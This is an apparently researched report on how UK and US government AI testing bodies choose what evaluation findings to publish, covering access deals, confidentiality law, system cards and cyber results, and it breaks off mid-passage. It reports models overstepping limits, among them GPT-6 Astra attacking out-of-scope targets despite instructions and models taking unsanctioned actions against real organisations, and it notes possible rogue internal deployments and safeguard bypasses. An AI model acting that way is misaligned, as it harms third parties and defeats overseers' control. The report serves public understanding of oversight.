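# How government AI testing institutes and national laboratories decide what to publish

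## The bodies that test AI models and the routes a finding can take

Since late 2023 the British and American governments have each run a small office that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the developer releases them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency better known for measurement and technical standards. The US government also studies AI at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. None of these organizations publishes everything it learns about AI models.

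### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later recalled that the speed of progress had surprised even them. His government had announced a Frontier AI Taskforce that April, with an initial £100 million. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

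*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that UK ministers presented to Parliament, gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

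UK AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so its staff work for a minister, and the minister answers to Parliament. As technology secretary, Peter Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses informed of its work. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and had no confirmation until that week.

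The institute is well funded by the standards of this field. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, put its annual budget at about £66 million and the government's 2025 award to it at £240 million. The following month ministers promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### CAISI and its three names

NIST set up the American testing body in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, after an executive order on AI from President Biden. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

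The third name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the two terms mean the same thing in law. By mid-October the press was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The office and its functions changed little, so this report uses "CAISI" for every period.

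NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks. Staff make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models, including for backdoors, and work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies on testing methods.

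Formally, CAISI answers to NIST, and through NIST to the commerce secretary. Its actual line of authority is less clear. In October 2026, The Information reported that the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISI officials under two of Trump's advisers, a report CNA covered in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, two former officials told the news agency AP that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The same AP story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director because the post had no permanent holder.

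AP put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put it at about $15 million because it included a year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It put UK AISI's funding at almost six times that $15 million. Both ratios imply British funding of between $80 million and $90 million, which roughly matches Mint's figure in pounds. Transformer also reported that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

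### The national laboratories and the TRAINS taskforce

Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories. The largest, such as Los Alamos and Sandia, each employ more than ten thousand people and spend billions of dollars a year, so CAISI's whole budget is a tiny fraction of theirs. Their scientists publish a great deal of open research, and some also design and maintain nuclear weapons. Secrecy law therefore affects daily work at a weapons laboratory in a way that it does not at NIST.

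The laboratories and CAISI meet in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced its founding on 20 November 2024, with CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, as chair. The founding members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, as well as the Defense Department, represented by its chief AI office and the National Security Agency. The Department of Homeland Security also joined with its cybersecurity agency, and the National Institutes of Health provided medical and biological expertise.

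By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. Members lend experts and equipment, develop tests together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, as well as cyberattack and conventional military capabilities. This mixture of agencies matters for publication because CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but it plans tests with agencies whose knowledge of the same subjects is often secret.

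### No power to demand a model

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. In the British institute's founding paper, ministers acknowledged that its work "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", and they relied on a pledge by the leading companies to provide it.

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, as recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three months later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The report led to a Commons question to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the Financial Times was right, the institute had no legal means of obtaining the model,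 because its access depends on companies' pledges.

The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful developers in its 2024 manifesto. In August 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging the government to deliver it. When Burnham raised the dangers of AI with company heads that November, he asked them to be transparent and offered UK AISI's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

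Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety data on advanced AI systems with the federal government, but Trump repealed it within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). CAISI now works by agreement with companies. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing both before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's staff, and that Congress had not written the office's responsibilities into law.

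Washington still has power over AI companies. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before, but Transformer judged that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers fought over among themselves. Legislation may change CAISI's position. Members of Congress were still working on frontier AI bills at the start of December 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

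The weakness matters for publication because an institute that publishes something a developer dislikes may not get access to that developer's next model. There is little public evidence of how often this worry changes what officials publish. The worry is still a reason to read the terms of access closely, since they are an institute's only claim to see a model.

### What a finding is and where it can end up

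The British founding paper defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass or fail mark. An evaluation finding is what the assessment showed about a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards (the measures that stop it giving harmful help). For example, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary told reporters (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

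Ministers promised in 2023 that the institute would share its findings with policymakers, companies, other countries and the public, but qualified the promise with the word "appropriately". In practice, a finding can end up in any of five places.

The most open route is a public report that names the model. UK AISI features on its home page a comparison it published, in which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST, and has assessed GLM-5.2, although Transformer reported that the administration stopped it publishing such assessments in June 2026. Both models are open-weight, meaning the developer has released the numbers that make up the trained model and anyone can run it. Testers therefore don't need the developer's permission and don't risk losing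 future access by being blunt.

Officials can also publish a result without saying which model produced it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and is separate from CAISI, did this in a report released in November 2026. Its investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information useful for planning an attack from each, in under twelve hours of testing. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) lists the four, but GAO's detailed findings do not identify which platform produced which result. There is a fair scientific case for leaving the names out, because GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms, and readers would have used the names to compare them.

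A third route is a paragraph in the developer's system card, the report that a company publishes alongside a model. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both included several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have told the companies about findings that did not appear in the cards. The company writes the card, so it chooses how to describe the institute's work and how much space to give it.

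Many findings presumably go no further than a private report to the developer. CAISI's agreements provide for feedback to companies on their models, and the minister in the Lords said the British institute had used its early access to Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance. If a developer fixes a flaw before release, the public may never learn that it existed.

Finally, a finding may stay inside government, either because it is classified or because nobody decides to release it. An unclassified document can still come out later. In November 2026 UK AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks from AI, and he then asked the institute to publish the letter. It appeared on 30 November as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August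 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Findings from a single test can take several of these routes. UK AISI's work on Mythos produced a public result and entries in Anthropic's system card. Anything else the testers told the company or ministers is not public.

### Why officials hold findings back

Four grounds account for most of what stays unpublished:

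- The developer's trade secrets: an evaluator who explains in print exactly how a company's filter failed may also have to explain how the company built it.
- Help to attackers: GAO withheld the prompts and methods that its investigators had used to get past the four platforms' safeguards.
- National security: to judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, a tester needs the correct answer, which may itself be secret.
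- Political risk: a finding can embarrass an administration or a company close to it, and critics quoted by AP worry that officials will mute CAISI's results in deference to the technology industry.

Officials can openly give any of the first three reasons. Few would ever put the fourth, politics, in writing, and it is hard to detect because they can attribute a political decision to any of the other three. Outsiders can just as easily be wrong in suspecting politics when an evaluator withheld a report only to keep a working attack out of print.

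There can be several reasons to withhold all or part of a document, and different people check for each. Suppose that CAISI and a national laboratory test how much an unreleased model knows about enriching uranium, and their draft paper includes the prompts that defeated its safeguards. The developer may ask to check the draft for trade secrets. The evaluators may take out the prompts until the developer has fixed the weakness. At the laboratory, a trained reviewer looks for classified information and another official considers export-control law. Political appointees may then decide whether to publish the paper. Any of them can delay the paper or cut it, and some can stop it. Readers of a shortened version usually can't tell who shortened it.

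## What institutes owe the developers who give them access

A company takes a risk when it lets a government institute test a model before release. The testers see an unannounced product, learn where it is weak, and often get a more dangerous version than the public will. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, because testers can't find out how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. A leaked copy that refuses nothing would be very useful to an attacker, so a company will want a promise of confidentiality before sharing one.

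In return for access, the developer gets testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons or state hacking that it couldn't learn from anyone it could hire. It can also say that a government has examined its model.

The details of what the institutes promise are hard to establish. None of the American agreements appears to be public. The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the one with Google DeepMind has no terms on confidentiality or on publishing results. Outsiders have to infer the rest from announcements, general law, and the fuller descriptions private evaluators have given of their own deals.

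### The American agreements

CAISI signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. These memoranda of understanding gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Findings could therefore pass between two governments, so any promise of secrecy presumably has to cover both. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

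On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* interpreted this as earlier deals with the same three companies, while MeriTalk interpreted it as the 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk's interpretation seems more likely, because those were the two deals NIST had publicly announced.

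NIST announced in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing. NIST wrote that the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary improvements to products, and a clear understanding "in government" of what AI can do and how the US compares with other countries. By that description, companies and officials are the ones who learn from the tests. Chris Fall, the director at the time, described the work as being in the public interest, but NIST did not announce whether CAISI may publish its findings, whether a company may read a draft, or how long officials must keep quiet. The Commerce Department later removed a section about the agreements from its website, Transformer reported, making even this information harder to find.

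### The British arrangements

The pledge behind British access dates from the Bletchley Park summit, where, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. UK AISI presumably has more detailed arrangements with each company by now, but the public documents are broad memoranda that the government signed in 2025 with Anthropic (February), OpenAI (July) and Google DeepMind (December). All three describe cooperation with the institute.

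DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) covers schools, scientific research and public services as well as security. Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and to share information about their abilities and emerging risks. The memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding and lasts 36 months. Its only clause on handling data concerns privacy law and personal data, and it has no clause on trade secrets, reviewing drafts or publishing test results.

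The two parties may still have agreed to confidentiality terms. They signed the memorandum "without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements", which leaves room for a separate non-disclosure agreement. Confidentiality terms would normally go in such an agreement, and a company lending out unreleased models would probably insist on one. This is an inference, since neither side has published one.

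UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second, narrower memorandum on the same day, for research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and joint publications, and names two initial subjects, which are monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer and AI's effect on the economy. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, called the work "foundational" research. The company is an author of any joint paper, so it has a say over every line. That's normal in science, but it means such a paper isn't an independent test of the company's products.

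### What counts as confidential

Sometimes even the existence of a test is secret. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received the same early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say. According to Hansard, he replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish results "where possible" within those limits.

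The rules at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for companies and publishes much of its work, help explain an answer like that. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. The most restricted level covers a non-public model's abilities, its testing timetable and its developer's name. Staff refer to such a model by an animal codename, even when talking to someone who knows which model it is. The policy also warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because people could then infer from a refusal to comment in another case that METR does have access. If Narayan had said yes for three companies and refused to comment on a fourth, he would have revealed the answer for the fourth.

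British officials apply this rule loosely, though. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had seen Mythos and Fable early. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Both statements came when the government wanted to show that its institute still mattered, so officials seem willing to set commercial sensitivity aside when that suits ministers, or perhaps when the company agrees.

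CAISI is also looking for ways to test models while learning fewer of their developers' secrets. It has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computation between organisations, to study evaluations that preserve privacy (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). The hope is that such methods could let a tester run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's secrets. An evaluator who never saw the company's secrets would have much less reason to let the company review a draft.

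### Who sees a draft, and what they may do to it

A company that reviews a draft report might be able to correct factual errors, ask for cuts to protect secrets, refuse consent to the whole report, or leave the arrangement before publication. Neither institute has published terms on any of these powers. METR has, and its terms have varied considerably between deals.

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to call them audits. Some later deals effectively gave the company a veto over certain evaluation reports, which METR had to submit for review and approval.

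METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information about how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response, to fix inaccuracies or add information.

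The companies still kept a lot of control. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the facts about itself, and the public might never have known it had taken part. They could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note.

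A veto over private facts is in principle much narrower than a veto over the whole report, because the evaluator can still state its conclusion even if it has to leave out some of the support. The difference shrinks when most of the evidence is private. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), one of its reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence the public can't see, such as internal test suites, though Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions.

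METR has a simple way to show readers what changed between drafts. In early 2026 it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, one sent in February and a revised one sent in March. METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the February review because it covered the report as METR originally received it. METR (2026) did the same in May for the section on automated research. Government institutes could add a similar note to their own reports, stating that the developer saw a draft and listing what changed. This would take little work and reveal no secrets.

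The institutes' agreements probably let a company correct facts and identify trade secrets, because officials would need that step to stay within the law. It is unknown whether any company has a right to approve what the institutes publish. In August 2026, UK AISI published a statement that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). A company with a veto might have blocked that statement, although Anthropic had less to gain from doing so because it had already admitted to similar incidents of its own.

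### Models that never come out

NIST says CAISI has tested models that their developers had not released, and some of these may never be released. No publicly disclosed term covers what happens to findings about models that are never released. The usual outlets don't fit, because a company has no reason to publish a system card for a model it doesn't release, and it will probably regard even the model's existence as a commercial secret.

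Such findings can still matter to the public, because a company can use a model internally for months without selling it. METR studied these internal systems in its pilot and concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them highly robust. METR could publish this because it reported on the industry as a whole and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. An institute could probably do the same without naming an unreleased model, if enough companies took part to keep each one from being identified.

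### What the law adds

Even when its memorandum with a developer is non-binding, an institute can't freely publish everything it knows. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, or confidential information about its processes and operations, unless the law authorises the disclosure. A convicted employee faces a fine or up to a year in prison and loses the job. The Act applies whether or not the company has a contract with the agency, and it explicitly covers what an official learns through an examination, which could well include a test of a model.

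It's less clear how much of a finding the Act protects. It plainly covers a description of how a company's filter works. A score showing that a model solved 12 of 20 hacking tasks is harder to classify, because the government produced the number itself. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue directly under the Act, but a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release information. Uncertainty about what the Act covers gives officials a strong personal reason to show the company a draft, even if the agreement doesn't require it.

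CAISI's deal with OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract that federal laboratories sign with outside partners. Federal law requires the agency to protect confidential information it gets from a CRADA partner, and allows it to withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years. NIST's announcements don't make clear whether CAISI's deals with AI developers are also CRADAs. If they are, CAISI has a further legal ground for withholding findings.

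British officials are subject to the common-law duty of confidence, which can bind someone who never signed anything. Under the standard test, from the 1960s case *Coco v Clark*, the information must be confidential in character, the recipient must have got it in circumstances that implied an obligation of confidence, and the recipient must have used it without permission, usually to the owner's detriment. Courts can excuse a disclosure that serves the public interest. So in principle a British official with an alarming finding has somewhat more freedom to disclose it than an American one, who needs some legal authority to do so. But the British official would have to be ready to defend the decision in court against a company whose next model the institute wants to test.

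### The system card as the usual channel

The easiest way around these difficulties is to let the developer publish the findings. It can disclose its own secrets without breaking any law, it knows whether it has fixed the flaw, and people who use the model will look at the system card anyway.

In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, working with UK AISI, had identified security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and it referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, also had the companies' own reports to draw on, along with a British government update that stressed the deep access developers had provided. The companies had an interest in describing cooperation and successful repair, and that description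 may well be accurate. But readers who wanted to know how serious the flaws were had to rely on the companies that had built the systems.

This channel can be uneven. The 2026 cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. One company might have edited out CAISI's findings, but two competitors are less likely to have done so independently, so the cause probably lies with the institutes or with something that affected both companies. CAISI may have found fewer flaws because it has a much smaller staff. It may also have done more of its work in classified settings, or agreed to terms that keep its findings out of company documents. Both companies were also dealing with the White House over whether they could release these models at all, which could have made them careful about printing a federal agency's criticism. The cards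 alone aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is right.

A system card is still better than no disclosure, and a company that lists an institute's findings is choosing to publish something embarrassing. But readers can't tell how many vulnerabilities the testers found in total. Three reported vulnerabilities might be all that the testers found, or only the three that the company had finished fixing.

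METR publishes its own reports and labels each one, which helps readers a bit more. In its *Featured Research*, tests of GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are labelled "Partnership", while a test of DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese open-weight models, is labelled "No company involvement". Readers can at least tell from the label when a developer had something to offer or withhold.

### Would harsh findings end access?

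Critics of voluntary testing think it obvious that an institute will lose access if it embarrasses developers. Defenders can reply that institutes have published unwelcome results and kept their access. The events of 2026 partly support both views.

In April, ministers wrote in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. The institute still got early access to Fable, a later Anthropic model. This is only weak evidence that institutes keep their access after unwelcome findings are made public, because a finding that a model is powerful isn't entirely bad for the company selling it.

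The August statement about unsanctioned actions was much less welcome. Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, though it had let American organisations do so. IT Pro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported that the company had declined to submit the model. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but the August statement had also criticised OpenAI's models, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week.

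The September decision may also have had nothing to do with publishing. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and British officials saw the September decision as part of a wider protectionist shift. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and described this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Anthropic had not explained the first refusal when IT Pro published the article. On this evidence, protectionism seems at least as likely a cause as resentment over a blog post. It would also better explain OpenAI's reported change of course, which came weeks after the August statement and after the Astra test.

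Companies also have reasons to keep cooperating with a government they are fighting. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court by May. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI continued anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If Anthropic had ended the agreement, it would have lost a friendly office in a hostile administration.

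So an open break after a harsh report looks less likely than critics suggest, though a handful of cases can't prove much. Needing access has a subtler effect on what evaluators choose to write. METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design of its pilot and some smaller judgments. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Cutting weak and marginal claims is good editing, but METR's account implies that it might have kept some of them if it hadn't needed the company. And METR is more independent than most, since it takes no money from AI companies, although it does accept large amounts of free model use from them and counts UK AISI among its funders.

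## How the UK AI Security Institute chooses what to publish

UK AISI set out its publication rule in February 2024, in two sentences of *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate its tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

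A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to answer them, making it look more capable than it was, or to get them wrong, hiding a dangerous ability. In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentioned the concern that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tasks.

The restrictions on results are less clear. "Proprietary" presumably refers to developers' trade secrets, but "sensitive" could cover anything from instructions for bypassing a filter to politically unwelcome results.

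Later statements haven't made the rule much clearer. In his January 2026 answer to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan added only that the institute aims to publish "where possible". AISI allows one to two weeks for its lightest, automated tests, including quality assurance and reporting, so somebody evidently checks the results before they are shared. But AISI doesn't appear to have published its internal sign-off procedure. Outsiders have to infer from its publications who approves a report, whether DSIT officials or a minister see it first, and how a reviewer decides that a detail is too dangerous to print.

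### From anonymous models to named ones

In May 2024 AISI published results for five language models that the public was already using. Its staff had tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own as agents, and whether users could get past their safeguards.

Despite the February rule, the institute was fairly open about its testing methods. AISI (2024) explained that it scored whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether it answered correctly, and whether it completed a task. A language model did some of the grading, and staff compared a sample of its grades with human ones.

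The institute did not name the models, so a company using one of them couldn't tell which results applied to it. The number of models is also slightly uncertain. Five months later UK AISI wrote that it had reported results for four models, and outsiders can't tell whether that was a mistake or it had stopped counting one.

UK AISI didn't need developers' permission to name these models, because anyone could use them. It may have left them unnamed to protect its future access to unreleased models. The institute had announced that February that it was starting to test models before release, and publicly ranking the companies could have strained its relations with them.

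By the end of 2024, AISI was naming the models it tested. It lists two joint evaluations with its American counterpart, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (18 December). The institutes tested both models before release but published their findings about four weeks after release for Claude and two weeks after for o1, so the developers, but not the public, could act on the findings before launch.

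In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across two years of testing. The institute had by then studied more than 30 systems, but the titles and summaries on its blog had named only five models (o1 and four versions of Claude). Although some of the papers behind those posts may name others, the public had probably never seen most of this testing broken down by model.

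The report's main findings were about the whole field. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier. Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Over a few generations of models, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours. Readers could learn that safeguards were improving, but not which developer's were best. The charts also drew on subsets of the institute's tasks, and readers had to trust the institute's claim that these were representative.

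### The detailed cyber results of 2026

UK AISI published much more detail about individual models in 2026, mostly about hacking. In its capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps.

In April the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It let the model use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), and performance was still improving at that limit. Mythos completed one cyber range and got stuck partway through another. The institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access.

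The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Mythos succeeded 68.6% of the time on expert-level challenges and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The UK AI Security Institute later found that a newer version of Mythos solved one cyber range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.

The September findings on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were about the model's behaviour. Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested it on simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. The filters that normally block hacking were switched off. After staff gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, it proposed attacking targets outside the scope of the exercise, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

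*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.5 made no such attacks. Astra still did so occasionally after staff rewrote the instructions to put only the listed, local systems in scope. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. The institute published these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out, so people who started using the model in between had no report from the institute itself.

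The newest results, from 1 December 2026, come from a range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI spent five months building with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

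GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

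| Published | Models named | What UK AISI reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None | Hacking, chemistry and biology, agent skills and safeguards in five public models | The models' names |
| November and December 2024, with the US institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o1 | Tests run before release | Any public account until after release |
| December 2025, Trends Report | None in the main findings | Trends across more than 30 systems | Most results for individual models |
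| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking challenges and two ranges | Any chemistry and biology results |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | How often models made unauthorised attacks in a simulation | Any chemistry and biology results |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | Success, time and cost on a well-defended range | Any chemistry and biology results |

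UK AISI has listed chemistry and biology among its testing priorities since it began, alongside hacking. But the only two 2026 posts filed under chemistry and biology on its blog, both from 26 October, are about specialised biological AI tools, not how much a general-purpose chatbot could help someone make a weapon. Meanwhile, the institute has published hacking results for Mythos, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and both versions of Astra.

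There are decent reasons for this imbalance. Companies can act on a warning about hacking, and the NCSC published advice for them on the day of the Zero Energy results. The public can do much less with a warning about pathogens, and a detailed score might show a would-be poisoner which model to use. Some of the biology work may also be classified. But a reader of the institute's blog could easily conclude that hacking is the main danger from advanced AI, when it may only be the one officials find easiest to discuss.

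### The tests that reached the real internet

UK AISI's fullest account of its own mistakes is about a test in late July 2026. Staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models over 122 runs. They gave the models internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

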